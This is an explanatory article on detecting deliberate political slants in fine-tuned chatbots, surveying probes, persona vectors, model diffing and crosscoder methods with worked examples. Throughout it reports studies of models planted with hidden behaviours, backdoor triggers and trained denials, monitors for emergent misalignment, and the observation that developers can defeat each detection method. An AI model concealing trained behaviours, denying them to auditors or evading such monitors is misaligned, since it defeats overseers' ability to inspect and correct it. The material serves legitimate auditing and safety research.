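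Fine-tuning usually changes a model's activations only slightly. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that activations before and after fine-tuning kept a cosine similarity above 0.96, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. A probe trained on one version of the model should therefore usually work on the other. But at a similarity of 0.96, the component of the new activation perpendicular to the old one is about 28 per cent of the new activation's length, so the auditor should check that the probe still sorts partisan texts correctly in the suspect model.

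For each prompt, the auditor records the activation at the last token, before the model starts to answer, and calculates the projection *z* = *w · h*. The result of the test is the shift

*D* = mean(*z* | suspect) − mean(*z* | reference).

The constant *b* would cancel out, so the formula omits it. Running the test with and without the chatbot's live system prompt would also help show whether a shift comes from the weights or from hidden instructions.

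Suppose the tax plan in the example is a Democratic proposal, so a slant against it should push projections toward the Republican side. The auditor scales the projections so that the average Democratic text scores −1 and the average Republican text scores +1. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented measurement on 100 neutral tax questions | Value |
|---|---|
| Reference model, mean projection | 0.05 |
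| Suspect model, mean projection | 0.45 |
| Shift *D* | 0.40 |
| Standard error of the shift | 0.05 |
| Shifts in five control models | 0.22, 0.25, 0.28, 0.30, 0.35 |
| Mean control shift | 0.28 |
| Suspect's shift beyond the control mean | 0.12 |

The shift is eight times its standard error, so the choice of questions is very unlikely to explain it. But the auditor also fine-tuned five control models from the reference on tax questions with ordinary answers, and they shifted by 0.28 on average, so political tuning could explain only the remaining 0.12.

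That remainder is weak evidence. The suspect moved further than all five controls, but an innocent model would also do so one time in six. With 19 controls, the chance would fall to one in 20. The auditor also has to guess what kind of questions the company used in training, and a poor guess would make the controls less comparable to the suspect.

### Why the test needs control models

Experiments suggest that fine-tuned models can realistically share a large activation shift. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 24 copies of the open model Qwen3-8B-Base, each toward a different trait, such as acquiring resources or caring about humans. They measured how far each copy's average activation moved on 50 neutral prompts. About half the length of each shift lay along one axis common to all 24 copies.

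Hunter and colleagues found that opposite traits did not produce opposite shifts. All 276 pairs of shifts pointed at least partly the same way. Even with the shared axis removed, the shifts for traits that looked like opposites in the models' behaviour were no more opposed than random pairs. The study did not compare left-wing with right-wing tuning, but both might also move a model in the same direction along a probe. Before interpreting the sign of a shift, an auditor should tune one copy of the reference model to the left and another to the right, and measure where each falls on the probe.

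Political test scores show a similar problem. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed models' scores regardless of what the training data contained. Every fine-tuning task significantly changed Mistral's scores on both the economic and the social scale. A control model trained on carefully balanced answers may also drift politically, as GPT-4.1 did when Graham and colleagues trained it on balanced economics data. Several controls trained on different ordinary answers are therefore safer than one supposedly neutral control.

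### Persona vectors, the closest tested case

The best evidence that projections can track what fine-tuning changes comes from research on character traits. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced the term "persona vector" for a direction that represents a trait such as flattery or malice, and used these vectors to monitor changes in a model's character during fine-tuning.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) use one set of system prompts to tell the model to display a trait and another to tell it to avoid the trait. They average the activations over the words of each set of answers and subtract one average from the other, the same calculation that gives the direction for hostility toward a tax plan.

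Zeng and colleagues extracted vectors for 53 traits in two open models, but none of the traits was political. Because gpt-oss-20b refused to write any "evil" answers, they had no activations to average for that trait and had to take the vector from a fine-tuned version of the model. An auditor would face the same problem with a chatbot that declines to write partisan answers.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to the audit above. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four open models and, at regular intervals, projected their activations on 115 neutral prompts onto seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They then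 trained a monitor to predict how often a model would give harmful answers from the shifts along these directions.

On three new datasets, the monitor missed 1.8 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0 per cent of the safe ones. A monitor using only a persona vector for "evil" missed 3.7 per cent, but its false-alarm rate was 25.5 per cent. With seven random directions, the monitor missed 43.9 per cent. The activations contain useful information about what training did. But a political audit that relies on one left-right direction resembles the single-vector monitor, and might well flag many models that were not politically tuned.

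Nghiem and colleagues also trained models on matched answers about extreme sports, some dangerous and some harmless. In Llama, the harmless training moved the activations 72 per cent as far as the dangerous training did. The monitor still distinguished the two by the pattern across the seven traits, with a false-alarm rate of 0.9 per cent.

The monitor did not transfer reliably. It missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied without adjustment to a larger Qwen model, although recalibration reduced the miss rate to 16.4 per cent. It also failed when the starting model was already misaligned, and a political audit could similarly fail if the reference model already had the slant. Nghiem and colleagues leave deliberately hidden behaviour to future research, and that would include a political slant a company was trying to hide.

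*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) provides more specific evidence that fine-tuning can install a direction. Its experiments trained models on number sequences written by another model that was instructed to adopt a trait. During training, their activations shifted steadily toward the direction for that trait. In a control trained on numbers from a model with neutral instructions, similarity to the trait direction stayed at about 0.1.

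### Responding to politics or taking a side

Even a shift well beyond the controls doesn't prove that a model favours one party, because the model may just respond more strongly to political content. Tam broke the partisan direction into features and found that one of the ten with the largest weights responded to heated rhetoric from both parties. Of the 30 tweets that activated it most, 16 came from one party and 14 from the other. Tuning a chatbot to be careful around political conflict might therefore move its activations along the partisan direction without making it favour either party.

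To tell these explanations apart, an auditor could use prompts that lean left and right as well as neutral ones, and fit a line to the two models' projections:

*z*(suspect) = *a* + *k* × *z*(reference).

If the suspect has only become more sensitive to politics, *k* should rise above 1. For example, reference scores of −1, 0 and 1 might become −1.5, 0 and 1.5, with left-leaning prompts moving left and right-leaning prompts moving right. If the suspect has shifted toward one side, *a* should change instead, and the scores might become −0.6, 0.4 and 1.4. The auditor should set the zero point using matched prompts about the two parties, because a badly placed zero would make extra sensitivity look like a preference. The auditor can then compare *a* and *k* with the control models' values to see how much of either change is ordinary.

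An auditor can also check the model's own answers. Tam's probe learned from other people's tweets, so it measures recognition of partisan writing. When a chatbot reads a conservative argument to rebut it, its activations may project onto the Republican side. The persona-vector method avoids some of this problem if the auditor asks for left-wing and right-wing answers to the same questions, because the subject matter then largely cancels out. Comparing the projections on ordinary answers would show whether the chatbot expresses a lean as well as recognising one.

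The shift might also reflect a change in how the model represents its likely user. Tam interprets the partisan direction as part of a model's representation of the user, although the experiments tested tweets and steering, not users. An auditor could check this by telling both models who is asking, using the one-sentence introductions from Törnberg and Schimmel. If the shift then disappears, the tuning may have changed the model's representation of its users more than its own lean.

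The sensitivity test then shows whether the internal difference affects a judgement. A shift in the projections, a steeper slope on the tax rating and more hostile written answers are together much better evidence of a slant than a shift in the projections alone.

### Slants that a party probe can miss

A probe measures the political axis defined by its training labels. One trained on American party labels might show nothing if a company tuned its chatbot to favour a territorial claim in Asia. Methods that find features without labels can help auditors detect slants they have not thought of.

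Even ordinary left-right politics may need more than one axis. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, trained separate probes for four contrasts: equality versus markets, liberty versus authority, global versus national outlooks, and progress versus tradition. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the directions that one method found for economic equality and civil authority had a correlation of 0.85, although they class the first as left-wing and the second as right-wing. By layer 28 the correlation was −0.17.

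Hu and colleagues trained the probes on statements written by GPT-4o and then tested them on statements from other sources. The four separate probes kept their accuracy, while a single left-right probe got worse. For the tax chatbot, an economic probe would probably work better than a party probe.

A narrow slant may also leave little trace on a general axis. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned left-wing and right-wing copies of four models on six topics and compared their neurons, the individual units inside a layer. About 4.35 per cent of neurons differed strongly between left and right on every topic, and about 0.65 per cent did so on only some topics.

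Copying the activations of the first group of neurons from a right-wing model into the original moved the original's answers to the right on all topics. Copying the activations of topic-specific neurons mostly affected answers on that topic. If a company confined its tuning to tax, much of the change might be in topic-specific neurons, so an auditor should test each politically important subject separately.

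Zhang and colleagues come closest to examining deliberate political tuning by inspecting a model's internals, but they made both copies of the model themselves and knew which was which. No known study has used a probe to successfully detect deliberate political fine-tuning in a model whose history the testers did not know.

Research on political censorship gives mixed evidence on how well such a test might work. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an activation-based method that gave a modest signal for censored topics in two Chinese models. On one measure, prompts on sensitive Chinese political subjects differed from harmless prompts by five standard deviations in Qwen2.5 but by less than one in DeepSeek. Both signals were much weaker than those from models with planted backdoors.

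Probes for lying have done better. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports AUCs of at least 0.98 for detecting politically motivated falsehoods in all but the smallest model tested. Its probes also detected denials of a hidden goal in most of eight planted models, with AUCs between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of them. Such a probe might catch the tax chatbot if it lied about the plan or denied having been tuned. It would be much less useful if the company had trained the chatbot to choose only true but damaging facts.

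## Comparing a model with its earlier version

Unlike a probe, model diffing does not require the auditor to guess the subject of a slant in advance. An auditor who has an earlier version of the chatbot can compare the two models' weights, activations or outputs. Each comparison produces a direction or a list of words, and the auditor then has to work out whether it reflects a political slant or ordinary training.

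### Subtracting the weights

Subtracting an earlier checkpoint from the example chatbot gives Δ*W* for every table of weights, but nobody can read a table of 16.8 million differences. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, rewrites the table as a sum of simple parts, with the largest first:

Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …, where σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

If *m* is the list of numbers that the table receives as input, fine-tuning has changed the table's output by

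Δ*W m* = σ₁(*v*₁ · *m*)*u*₁ + σ₂(*v*₂ · *m*)*u*₂ + …

Here *v*₁ is an input pattern, and *v*₁ · *m* measures how well the current input matches it. The table adds the direction *u*₁ to the activation, multiplied by both the match and the strength σ₁. If σ₁ is 3 and the match is 2, the table adds six times *u*₁. In the tax chatbot, *v*₁ might match questions about the tax plan, and *u*₁ might push the model toward contemptuous words.

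Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, recorded how closely activations aligned with the strongest *u* directions in each layer during ordinary conversations, then flagged any input whose alignment fell outside the usual range. They tested this method on models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged at least 93 per cent of triggered conversations and fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary ones.

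They also audited three widely used open models in which nobody had planted anything, running a million conversations through each. GPT-5.1 then summarised the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each direction. Six directions in Qwen 2.5 7B, about 0.5 per cent of the total, had summaries that mentioned politics, such as "Mostly Chinese political essays". Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B had none. Qwen does follow the Chinese government's position on questions such as Taiwan, but the summaries give only the topic of the conversations, not the political position they favour.

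Finding no political direction is weak evidence that a model was not politically tuned. OLMo's developers publish their fine-tuning data, and Zhong and Raghunathan found political content in 1.74 to 3.74 per cent of the examples they sampled. They suggest that this training may not have changed OLMo's behaviour much, but the method may also have missed a change. The method cannot reveal a behaviour that never occurs in the conversations the auditor supplies.

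### Turning a direction into words

An auditor can also translate a direction straight into vocabulary, without collecting any conversations. At its last layer, a language model multiplies the activation by a table *U* to give every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The logit lens applies this final step to a direction *x* from an earlier layer:

scores(*x*) = *U* norm(*x*),

where norm rescales the vector as the model itself would. Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of words.

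This shortcut can fail because it skips the layers in between. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains that the logit lens works near the output but often fails in earlier layers, where the model has not yet rotated its representations into the form the last layer uses. A middle-layer direction for "reckless" might therefore decode as gibberish.

Gurnee and colleagues introduced a correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how a small nudge to the activation at layer ℓ would change the final activation, both at the same token and at later ones. A table of such rates of change is called a Jacobian. Averaging it over many texts gives one table for each layer:

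*J*ℓ = mean(∂*h*final / ∂*h*ℓ), and scores(*x*) = *U* norm(*J*ℓ*x*).

The resulting words are the ones the direction tends to make the model say, now or later in the text. For a model disposed to write malicious code, the J-lens produced "secretly" and "trick". But its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and it handles only concepts that fit in a single token. An auditor of the tax chatbot should therefore expect "tax" or "reckless", not a phrase describing the plan.

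Ayonrinde and Lindsey developed a refinement called the J++-lens. It sorts activations into eight groups, calculates a separate Jacobian for each and combines them in a weighted sum:

*J*++ = *w*₁*J*₁ + *w*₂*J*₂ + … + *w*₈*J*₈.

The weights are higher for groups whose readings make sense on simple puzzles. For example, when the model is asked how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, a good lens should show "heart". Neither lens needs examples of the behaviour the auditor is looking for.

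### Subtracting the activations

Fine-tuning on a single subject can change a model's activations even on text about something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, turned this side effect into a test called the Activation Difference Lens. They ran the tuned model and its earlier version on the first five tokens of 10,000 pieces of web text, and averaged the difference at a middle layer:

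δ*ⱼ* = mean(*h*tuned,*ⱼ* − *h*earlier,*ⱼ*), for token positions *j* = 1 to 5.

They decoded the difference δ with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts δ into a prompt about repeating words and records what the model writes next. They also steered the tuned model along δ. One model had learned a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its response mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

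Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 planted models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Most had been trained on invented documents containing false facts. Others had been trained to give harmful advice, conceal a secret word or express a liking for cats. An AI agent built on GPT-5 received the decoded words and steered answers, and could send up to five prompts to both versions of the model. It identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

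The gap was wider for details of the training. With the activation differences, the agent gave a largely complete description for 30 per cent of the models, compared with 1 per cent without them.

The auditor may not need the checkpoint from just before the suspicious training. In one experiment, Minder and colleagues compared models that had learned false facts with the base models from before chat training. The difference then also included the effects of chat training, but the agent did about equally well. If the company behind the tax chatbot had deleted its later checkpoints, the auditor might be able to use a published base model instead.

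The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cake, a model can reduce its errors by keeping the idea of cake slightly active all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the component of the tuned model's activations along δ with the earlier model's values. All three models they tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

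More varied training should therefore leave a fainter trace, and it did. Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into a fixed set of 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the trace substantially. With equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded the grade for naming the broad subject. The mixing also weakened the false beliefs themselves in one small Llama model, but the other models kept more of theirs. Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace.

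If a company tuned its finished chatbot only on tax answers, the tuning would probably leave a clear trace for an auditor to find. If the company mixed the same answers into a large general training run, the trace might be too faint for this method to detect. However, in the experiments by Graham and colleagues, mixing also weakened the political shift.

### Comparing the outputs

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found a way to pick up fainter traces without looking inside the model. Their method needs only the logits, and works as long as both models divide text into the same tokens. For a token *v* after a text *x*, the difference is

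Δ*ᵥ*(*x*) = logit*ᵥ*(tuned, *x*) − logit*ᵥ*(earlier, *x*).

The auditor runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts, which gives 30,000 positions. At each position, the auditor lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then counts how many lists each token appears in:

*s*(*v*) = number of positions at which *v* is among the 100 largest increases.

The tokens with the highest counts indicate what the fine-tuning changed. Suppose it moved "reckless" from the 5,000th most likely next token to the 500th at thousands of positions. The chatbot would still almost never write the word there, so a tester reading its answers wouldn't notice the change, but the count would reveal it.

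Kocher and colleagues repeated the experiment of mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Their method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every ratio, up to two ordinary documents for each fine-tuning document. Their agent also wrote better descriptions of the training.

Kocher and colleagues then tried a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Other researchers had planted 52 false beliefs in it about which answers AI training rewards, then trained it to hide them. The top tokens were related to about a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched a belief that recipes score better when they include it. But Kocher and colleagues had the list of beliefs to compare with the tokens. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would have a starting point for questions but would not know what the model had learned.

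The choice of texts also affects what the comparison finds. With Spanish texts, it produced words for colours, which matched a planted belief about answers in Spanish. An auditor of the tax chatbot should therefore include political writing in every language the chatbot supports.

A single list of tokens can mix several subjects. Kocher and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorisation, a clustering technique, to group tokens whose scores rose in the same contexts. For a model trained on false claims about both baking and computer code, the technique put most of the baking words in one group and most of the coding words in another. A similar technique might help separate a political slant from the effects of harmless training.

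### A model tuned against Elon Musk

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) applies all three kinds of comparison to the same planted models. One of these models disparaged Elon Musk, which makes it the closest match to the tax chatbot.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 2,483 examples. Of these, 496 were questions about Musk with clearly negative answers, a design they took from an earlier study, ToxScreen. The rest included neutral answers about 20 other public figures. The model that wrote the negative answers was instructed to criticise Musk through tone and judgement of publicly reported matters, without inventing facts.

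The training worked. A judge model rated the answers as negative for 100 per cent of new questions about Musk and 1 per cent of unrelated prompts. The rate was 97 per cent when the questions called him "the SpaceX founder", a description that did not appear in the training data.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with neutral answers about Musk. They compared each of the two models with the original Qwen model and decoded the differences into ranked lists of words. To merge the lists from layers 8 to 31, they gave each token *t* the score

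ρ(*t*) = Σ 1 / (60 + *r*ℓ(*t*)),

where *r*ℓ(*t*) is its best rank at layer ℓ. This formula rewards words that rank fairly high in many layers over words that come first in only one.

Merging variants of the same word left 72,558 tokens in the vocabulary. They recorded the highest rank reached by any of 12 words of negative judgement, including "promises", "broken", "erratic" and "reckless".

| Method | Model tuned against Musk | Control model |
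|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 31 | 3,458 |
| Weights, J-lens | 85 | 2,088 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 20 | 3,143 |
| Activations, logit lens | 2,209 | 1,477 |
| Activations, J-lens | 2,572 | 4,962 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2,126 | 7,021 |
| Activations, Patchscope | Not ranked | 5,303 |
| Outputs, Diff Mining | 116 | 1,641 |

Some of these ranks are less impressive than they look, because each is the best rank among 12 words. If the 12 words were ranked at random among 72,558, the highest would rank about 5,600th on average and would reach the top 2,209 nearly a third of the time. The activation results are therefore not much better than chance. With the logit lens, the negative words ranked higher in the innocent control than in the model tuned against Musk.

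The weight comparison with the J++-lens did much better, with a rank of 20. A random set of words would rank that high only about once in 300 tries. The control model's rank was 3,143, so training on questions about Musk was not enough to produce the high rank. Diff Mining's rank of 116 is also better than expected by chance, since a random set would rank that high about once in 50 tries.

The comparison is a little unfair to the Activation Difference Lens. To score every method the same way, Petrowitsch and colleagues left out the steering and the AI agent that Minder and colleagues used. An agent given steered answers might have noticed the hostility to Musk.

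The 20th-place rank also depends on how the auditor combines the lists. It fell as low as 136th when Petrowitsch and colleagues used fewer directions from each layer, and rose to 7th when they gave more weight to the top positions. In the best single layer, all three weight methods ranked a negative word first, but a real auditor wouldn't know which layer to trust.

Planted behaviors were easier to detect in other models. One model brought whales into its answers whenever a prompt contained a code, and another did so whenever the subject was classical music. The weight comparison with the J++-lens ranked a whale word first for the code model and fourth for the music model. No single word identifies disparagement, and the same would be true of most political slants.

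Petrowitsch and colleagues also had help that an auditor would lack, because they chose the 12 words after comparing the planted model's answers with the control's. An auditor would have to read the list without knowing what to look for and notice that several of the top words were unflattering.

### Finding the subject of the slant

Petrowitsch and colleagues reversed the weight comparison to look for the trigger, because a list of hostile words does not show whom the model is hostile to. In this case, the trigger was the topic of Musk.

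The first version used the *u* directions, which describe what the tuned model adds to its activations. The reversed version uses the *v* directions of the tables that read those activations, because they describe the inputs that the tuned model has learned to respond to. Petrowitsch and colleagues put every token in the vocabulary into a short prompt, recorded its activation *h*(*t*) in the early layers, and measured how well it matched each direction:

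match(*t*) = |*v* · *h*(*t*)| / ‖*h*(*t*)‖, with *v* scaled to length one.

They adjusted these scores to make them comparable across directions and layers, kept each token's best match in each layer, and averaged these over the first eight layers.

"Musk" ranked first among the 72,558 tokens, "Elon" third, "Tesla" fourth and "SpaceX" sixth. Four existing methods for finding triggers did far worse, ranking their highest Musk-related word between 1,800th and 40,660th.

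The control model gave almost the same result, with a Musk-related word in second place. It had learned to discuss Musk neutrally, so the ranking shows only that the fine-tuning data contained many questions about him. The suspect model's top ten words also included "Trump", "Zuckerberg" and "Buffett", probably because the training data contained neutral answers about other public figures.

In the tax chatbot's case, finding the party's name at the top of the list would not be enough to show a slant, because training the chatbot to give balanced answers about the party might produce the same list. An auditor would need to ask both versions of the model about each candidate word and compare the answers. The list is still useful because it narrows tens of thousands of possible subjects to a handful.

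Control models also showed that an apparent detection of a hidden behaviour was false. Another planted model refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a secret word. In a version made with LoRA, the J++-lens ranked a word associated with refusals first. It ranked such a word second in the control, which always refused. The ranking therefore reflected the fine-tuning on refusals, and the hidden exception made no visible difference to it.

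Even a control as close as the model's earlier version leaves some innocent explanations open. For example, a chatbot trained to handle customer complaints might also give more weight to the words "broken" and "promises" without disparaging any particular person.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another test for a hidden behaviour, which is to fine-tune 3 to 25 per cent of a model's parameters toward it. Models that already have the behaviour then show it more strongly than models that don't. The test distinguished five models with planted behaviours from controls that differed only in the hidden behaviour. Training too large a share of the parameters removed the difference, presumably because any model can learn a behaviour with enough training. An auditor could use the method to test for a specific suspected behaviour,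 such as hostility to one party's tax policy.

### Keeping only the strongest part of a change

A company might also train its chatbot to deny having a slant. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that tries to remove the denial and keep the slant. It calculates the singular value decomposition of each weight difference and throws away everything except the largest part:

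Δ*W* ≈ σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ.

The auditor adds these reduced differences to the earlier model and questions the resulting model. This method, called rank-one truncation, relies on an unconfirmed guess that the hidden behaviour makes up the strongest part of the change and that the training to hide it is in the weaker parts.

The test used 56 models that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built for *AuditBench*. Each had been given one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. The truncated models answered 15 questions about any unusual habits. An AI investigator then read the answers and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, succeeding if any of them was correct.

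The method succeeded in 85 to 98 per cent of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned from demonstrations, meaning example conversations that display the behaviour, it succeeded in only 18 to 38 per cent, which is close to what simpler methods achieve. The company in the tax example would most likely train on demonstrations, so auditors would probably face the harder case.

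The type of question may explain part of the gap. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour can describe that behaviour more easily. Before any training to hide their behaviour, the document-trained models disclosed it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 10.5 per cent for the others. Asking the truncated tax chatbot about the tax plan might work better than asking whether it has any unusual habits.

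The planted models were also unusually well suited to the method, because each had one hidden behaviour and used LoRA. On the model with 52 planted beliefs, keeping only the strongest part revealed none of them, and keeping the three strongest revealed three.

### Features and trained descriptions

Another approach compares the two models through their features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that finds features in one model's activations. A crosscoder does this for two models at once, with one shared set of amounts *z* and a separate dictionary *D* for each model:

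*h*earlier ≈ *D*earlier *z*, and *h*tuned ≈ *D*tuned *z*.

Every feature has a vector *d* in each dictionary. Comparing the lengths of the two vectors shows which model uses the feature:

*R* = ‖*d*earlier‖ / (‖*d*earlier‖ + ‖*d*tuned‖).

A value near 0.5 means both models use it about equally, while a value near 0 means it belongs mainly to the tuned model.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss narrow fine-tuning. Their training rewards them for reproducing activations accurately, and a small political change contributes little to the total error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a penalty for failing to reproduce the difference between the models:

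penalty = ‖(*h*tuned − *h*earlier) − (*D*tuned − *D*earlier)*z*‖².

They also reserved 80 per cent of the dictionary for features that the models do not share, and applied the penalty only to those features.

In tests on ten models with planted behaviours, the new crosscoder found features that strengthened or weakened those behaviours when Kassem and colleagues steered with them. One model had learned false claims about abortion in Kansas, and its strongest feature responded to words such as "abortion", "Kansas", "vote" and "turnout". These words identify the political subject quite precisely, but an auditor would still need to steer with the feature and read the model's answers to see what it had learned about that subject.

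Kassem and colleagues report results about as good as those of the Activation Difference Lens, without using an AI agent. Their method requires more resources, since training the crosscoder took about 200 million tokens of text. That text normally included some of the fine-tuning data, which an auditor might not have, but leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

Researchers can also train a model to describe its own changes. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 small fine-tunes of a model, each trained to show a fondness for a different topic only after a secret code. They used 4,660 of these to train an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model name its topic when asked. On the other 100, the models' descriptions of their topics averaged 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy. A second AI model, guessing the topic from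 a fine-tuned model's answers to 20 ordinary questions, averaged 1.38.

The adapter still worked when the type of trigger was not in its training data. But it works only on models tuned from the same original, and it performed less well on full fine-tuning for one of the two models tested. Goel and colleagues trained it to name topics, so an auditor of the tax chatbot would first need to make thousands of models with known political slants and train a new adapter on them.

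### From small planted models to commercial chatbots

The greatest uncertainty is how well these methods would work on a slant that makes up a small part of a company's training. In the models that Petrowitsch and colleagues built, between 20 and 50 per cent of the fine-tuning examples displayed the planted behaviour, with the Musk model at the lower end. They did not test smaller shares. A company could mix a few hundred slanted answers about tax into hundreds of thousands about other subjects. The largest parts of the weight difference would then mostly come from the ordinary training, and the slant's effect could be too small to appear among them.

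Petrowitsch and colleagues also used a single small model, with 4 billion parameters, and trained each planted version once, so they advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. Results from Minder and colleagues at 32 billion parameters and Kocher and colleagues at 70 billion suggest that model diffing can still work on larger models, but the largest commercial models may behave differently.

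A developer who anticipates a particular method can defeat it, and Petrowitsch and colleagues defeated each family of methods they tested at least once. An auditor should therefore compare weights as well as activations or outputs, and should not clear a model just because one comparison found nothing.

None of these methods can reveal a tilt that the earlier version already has, such as one from pretraining.

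## Comparing a model with other developers' models

Outside auditors often cannot get the checkpoint from before the suspected tuning, because the company has deleted it or refuses to share it. They can still compare the suspect model with one from another developer. This may even reveal a slant from pretraining, which a comparison with an earlier version of the same model would miss because both versions would share it. But models from different developers differ in thousands of ways, most of them unrelated to politics.

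Subtracting one model from the other doesn't work here because their weight tables may have different sizes and the individual numbers in their activations don't correspond. The models may even divide text differently, so that "1989" is one token for one model and two tokens, "198" and "9", for the other. Some feature methods also need matching checkpoints. For example, stage-wise diffing, described in the online interpretability series Transformer Circuits Thread, follows features through successive rounds of fine-tuning and requires two checkpoints of the same model and the data that trained them.

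### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids the problem because the two models share only the feature amounts *z*, and each has its own dictionary *D*. If feature 500 represents Hong Kong, its vector can contain 4,096 numbers in one dictionary and 2,880 in the other.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the loss that a standard crosscoder tries to minimise for models A and B:

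loss = ‖*h*ᴬ − *D*ᴬ*z*‖² + ‖*h*ᴮ − *D*ᴮ*z*‖² + λ Σ *zᵢ*(‖*dᵢ*ᴬ‖ + ‖*dᵢ*ᴮ‖).

The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder reproduces each model's activations. The last term penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets its weight.

This loss favours features that both models share. Suppose a feature reduces the error by 5 and adds 3 to the penalty in each model that uses it. It improves the loss by 2 if one model uses it and by 4 if both do. When the dictionary is too small to represent everything, training therefore makes most of its features shared. A feature exclusive to one model must cover several things at once to reduce the loss enough to be included. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with a fine-tuned one, the exclusive features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to apparently unrelated texts.

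The penalty can also make a shared concept look exclusive to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains that when a concept contributes less to one model than to the other, training may shrink its vector in the first model's dictionary to zero, even though that model represents the concept.

### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, changed the design to make exclusive features easier to find. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into three parts before training starts: features for A only, features for B only and shared features. The loss becomes

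loss = ‖*h*ᴬ − *D*ᴬ*z*(A-only and shared)‖² + ‖*h*ᴮ − *D*ᴮ*z*(B-only and shared)‖² + α*L*,

where *L* is a small extra term that revives features that have stopped responding to any text. A fixed budget averaging 200 active features per token replaces the penalty. An A-only feature has no vector in B's dictionary, so training cannot gain anything by making it shared.

The dictionary held 131,072 features, and in the main version Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5 per cent of them, or about 6,550, for each model. They trained it on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, using equal amounts of web text and chat. When the models split a word into different tokens, they matched the activations at the last token of the word. Collecting the activations took a day on three high-end graphics processors, and training then took about a day on one, which a university laboratory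 could afford.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the method on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. The new design recovered more of these exclusive concepts than the standard crosscoder did. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept, which is probably the normal situation with real models. It also usually raised more false alarms. Some were shared concepts placed in the wrong part of the dictionary, and others matched no concept. They accept the extra false alarms because an auditor can test and discard them, but will never investigate a feature that the search missed.

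The researchers choose the size of the reserved sets, and training would probably fill many of the places in them even if the two models were identical. The number of exclusive features therefore doesn't measure how different two models are.

### Checking that a feature is exclusive

To test individual features without relying on the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map that translates one model's activations into the other's. They used it to translate a feature's vector from model A to model B, then steered A with the original and B with the translation. Both models answered open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" at steering strengths from 0 to 10. Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similarly the two models' answers changed, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical), and

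exclusivity = 6 − similarity.

A score of 5 means the translated feature did not have the same effect in the other model. Features from the reserved sets got this score more often than the most exclusive features of a standard crosscoder did.

But a feature can also score 5 because the translation failed. One such feature made Llama talk about floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat phrases like "the user is the user". Qwen can presumably discuss floating islands, so the test shows only that this vector had no working equivalent. Other features with the top score responded to descriptions of hiking trails, leap-year calculations and the web-programming framework Django. A high score is a reason to look at a feature more closely, but weak evidence of a meaningful difference between the models.

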